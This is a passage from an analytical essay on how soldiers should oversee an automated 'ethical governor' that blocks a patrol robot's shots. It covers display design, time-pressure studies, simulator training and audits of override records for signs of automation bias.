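He now knows that an override would have to set aside two safeguards rather than one. The direction of movement also suggests that the object may be a folded stretcher. Training needs to warn soldiers that a score of 0.83 does not mean an 83% chance of a weapon in a town where few people carry one.

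The evidence for showing movement comes from the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew, Cummings writes, thought an airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing away. The display didn't show how fast the airliner's altitude was changing, so the controllers had to work it out in their heads or on paper during combat. But investigators also blamed an overly complex display, so adding every available fact would be a mistake. No study shows which facts soldiers need when a governor blocks a shot, and a force would have to test this with its own crews.

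The screen should also show the competing values side by side. If the robot fires, it may kill two stretcher-bearers and hit people in the clinic. If it holds fire and the object is a launcher, six soldiers are exposed. Showing only the risk to the clinic would hide the danger to the patrol, and showing only that danger would make an override look like the obvious choice. Showing the two risks one after the other could also bias the decision, as may have happened with the cadets who heard opposing moral arguments in turn.

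The 2015 paper *Design for responsibility* proposes a related idea, a "partnership architecture" that combines concurrent views of the world with working agreements so that operators use appropriate information when they decide. A working agreement for this patrol might be that the robot always reports a refusal aloud and one named soldier always answers. There seems to be no evidence yet on whether either idea improves decisions about a governor's refusals.

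### Fifteen seconds or four

Time pressure is the one choice on which researchers have tested soldiers directly, though with AI advice and no veto. In their experiment with 36 Belgian cadets and officers, Salatino and colleagues also varied the time to decide on an attack, allowing either 15 or 4 seconds. In the morally difficult trials, an attack could kill enemies but harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could cost allied lives. After each decision, participants saw an image of the outcome and rated their responsibility from −100 to 100:

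| Time to decide | All trials | Morally difficult trials |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| 4 seconds | 70.8 | 70.3 |

The fall was statistically significant but small. It was 2.4 points overall, less than half the fall linked to AI advice. Participants attacked in 60% of the difficult trials, and the paper reports no effect of time or advice on how often they attacked.

Salatino and colleagues take the lower ratings as evidence that hurried people rely too much on machines. This goes further than their data, because the ratings measure how responsible participants felt, and they don't report how often participants followed the advice. Two earlier studies they summarise are more relevant. In one, people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to check X-rays of luggage. They did worse with the shorter time, with or without automated help, and they agreed with many wrong recommendations. In the other,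 people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions noticed fewer errors in automated advice when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

For the patrol, this supports a rule that a countdown must never end in a shot. If the corporal does nothing, the weapon stays locked. A force might also make him wait ten seconds before he can request an override, but no one has tested such a delay, and it could be fatal if the object is a launcher. Moving behind cover first would give him more time without that risk.

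### Practice without the governor

Soldiers who always work with a governor may lose the habit of looking for what it detects, as the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study may have done. The remedy is to switch it off in simulators, but never on patrol. Some sessions could show the corporal a launcher, a ladder and a stretcher in the same poor light, with no verdict on the screen. Others could include wrong refusals and wrong approvals, so that he learns how the governor fails. An update that changes what the governor blocks can make his mental model wrong, so he would need new practice after each one.

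No trial has shown how much practice would be enough, or whether it preserves moral judgement at all. Lucas, Syse and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, summarise Hovd's view that professional roles and institutions help define military virtues. The lawyers and staff officers who choose the 100-metre limit should therefore practise as well as the patrol, by judging cases like this one without the governor and comparing their answers with its output.

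### What the records can reveal

After the mission, someone outside the patrol's chain of command should review every override and a random sample of the other decisions. If 10 of 500 approved shots were wrong, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 65% of the time.

The records can also suggest that soldiers have stopped judging, but each sign has an innocent explanation:

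| Sign in the records | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides are near zero | The governor is rarely wrong | Compare with its error rate in tests |
| Justifications are identical | The menu offers only one phrase that fits | Compare the words with the images |
| Soldiers decide within two seconds | The scenes are clear | See whether doubtful scenes take longer |
| Final judgements always match the governor's | It is usually right | Plant wrong verdicts in training |

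Suppose tests showed that 2% of refusals were wrong, and a unit's log has 400 refusals and no overrides. At that rate, about eight of the refusals would be wrong. If the soldiers had even a 50% chance of noticing and overriding each wrong refusal, the chance of finding no overrides would be under 2%. Either the governor works better in the field than in tests, or the soldiers aren't questioning it, or they think an override will get them into trouble. Reviewers would have to interview the soldiers to find out which. Reviewers also need to compare how long soldiers take over hard and clear cases. In the Belgian pilot study, cadets took about twice as long over dilemmas as over clear targets, so a crew that spends two seconds on both is probably not weighing the hard cases.

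The same records help the corporal if the refusal has a bad outcome. Suppose the object was a launcher and its crew later killed one of his soldiers. The fuller record would show that he had suspected a weapon, seen the two people walking towards the clinic, sent up a drone and moved his patrol behind cover. An investigator might still think he chose wrongly, but could see that he made a choice and what he based it on. With a bare screen and no first entry, the log would show only that the governor blocked a shot and nobody overrode it.
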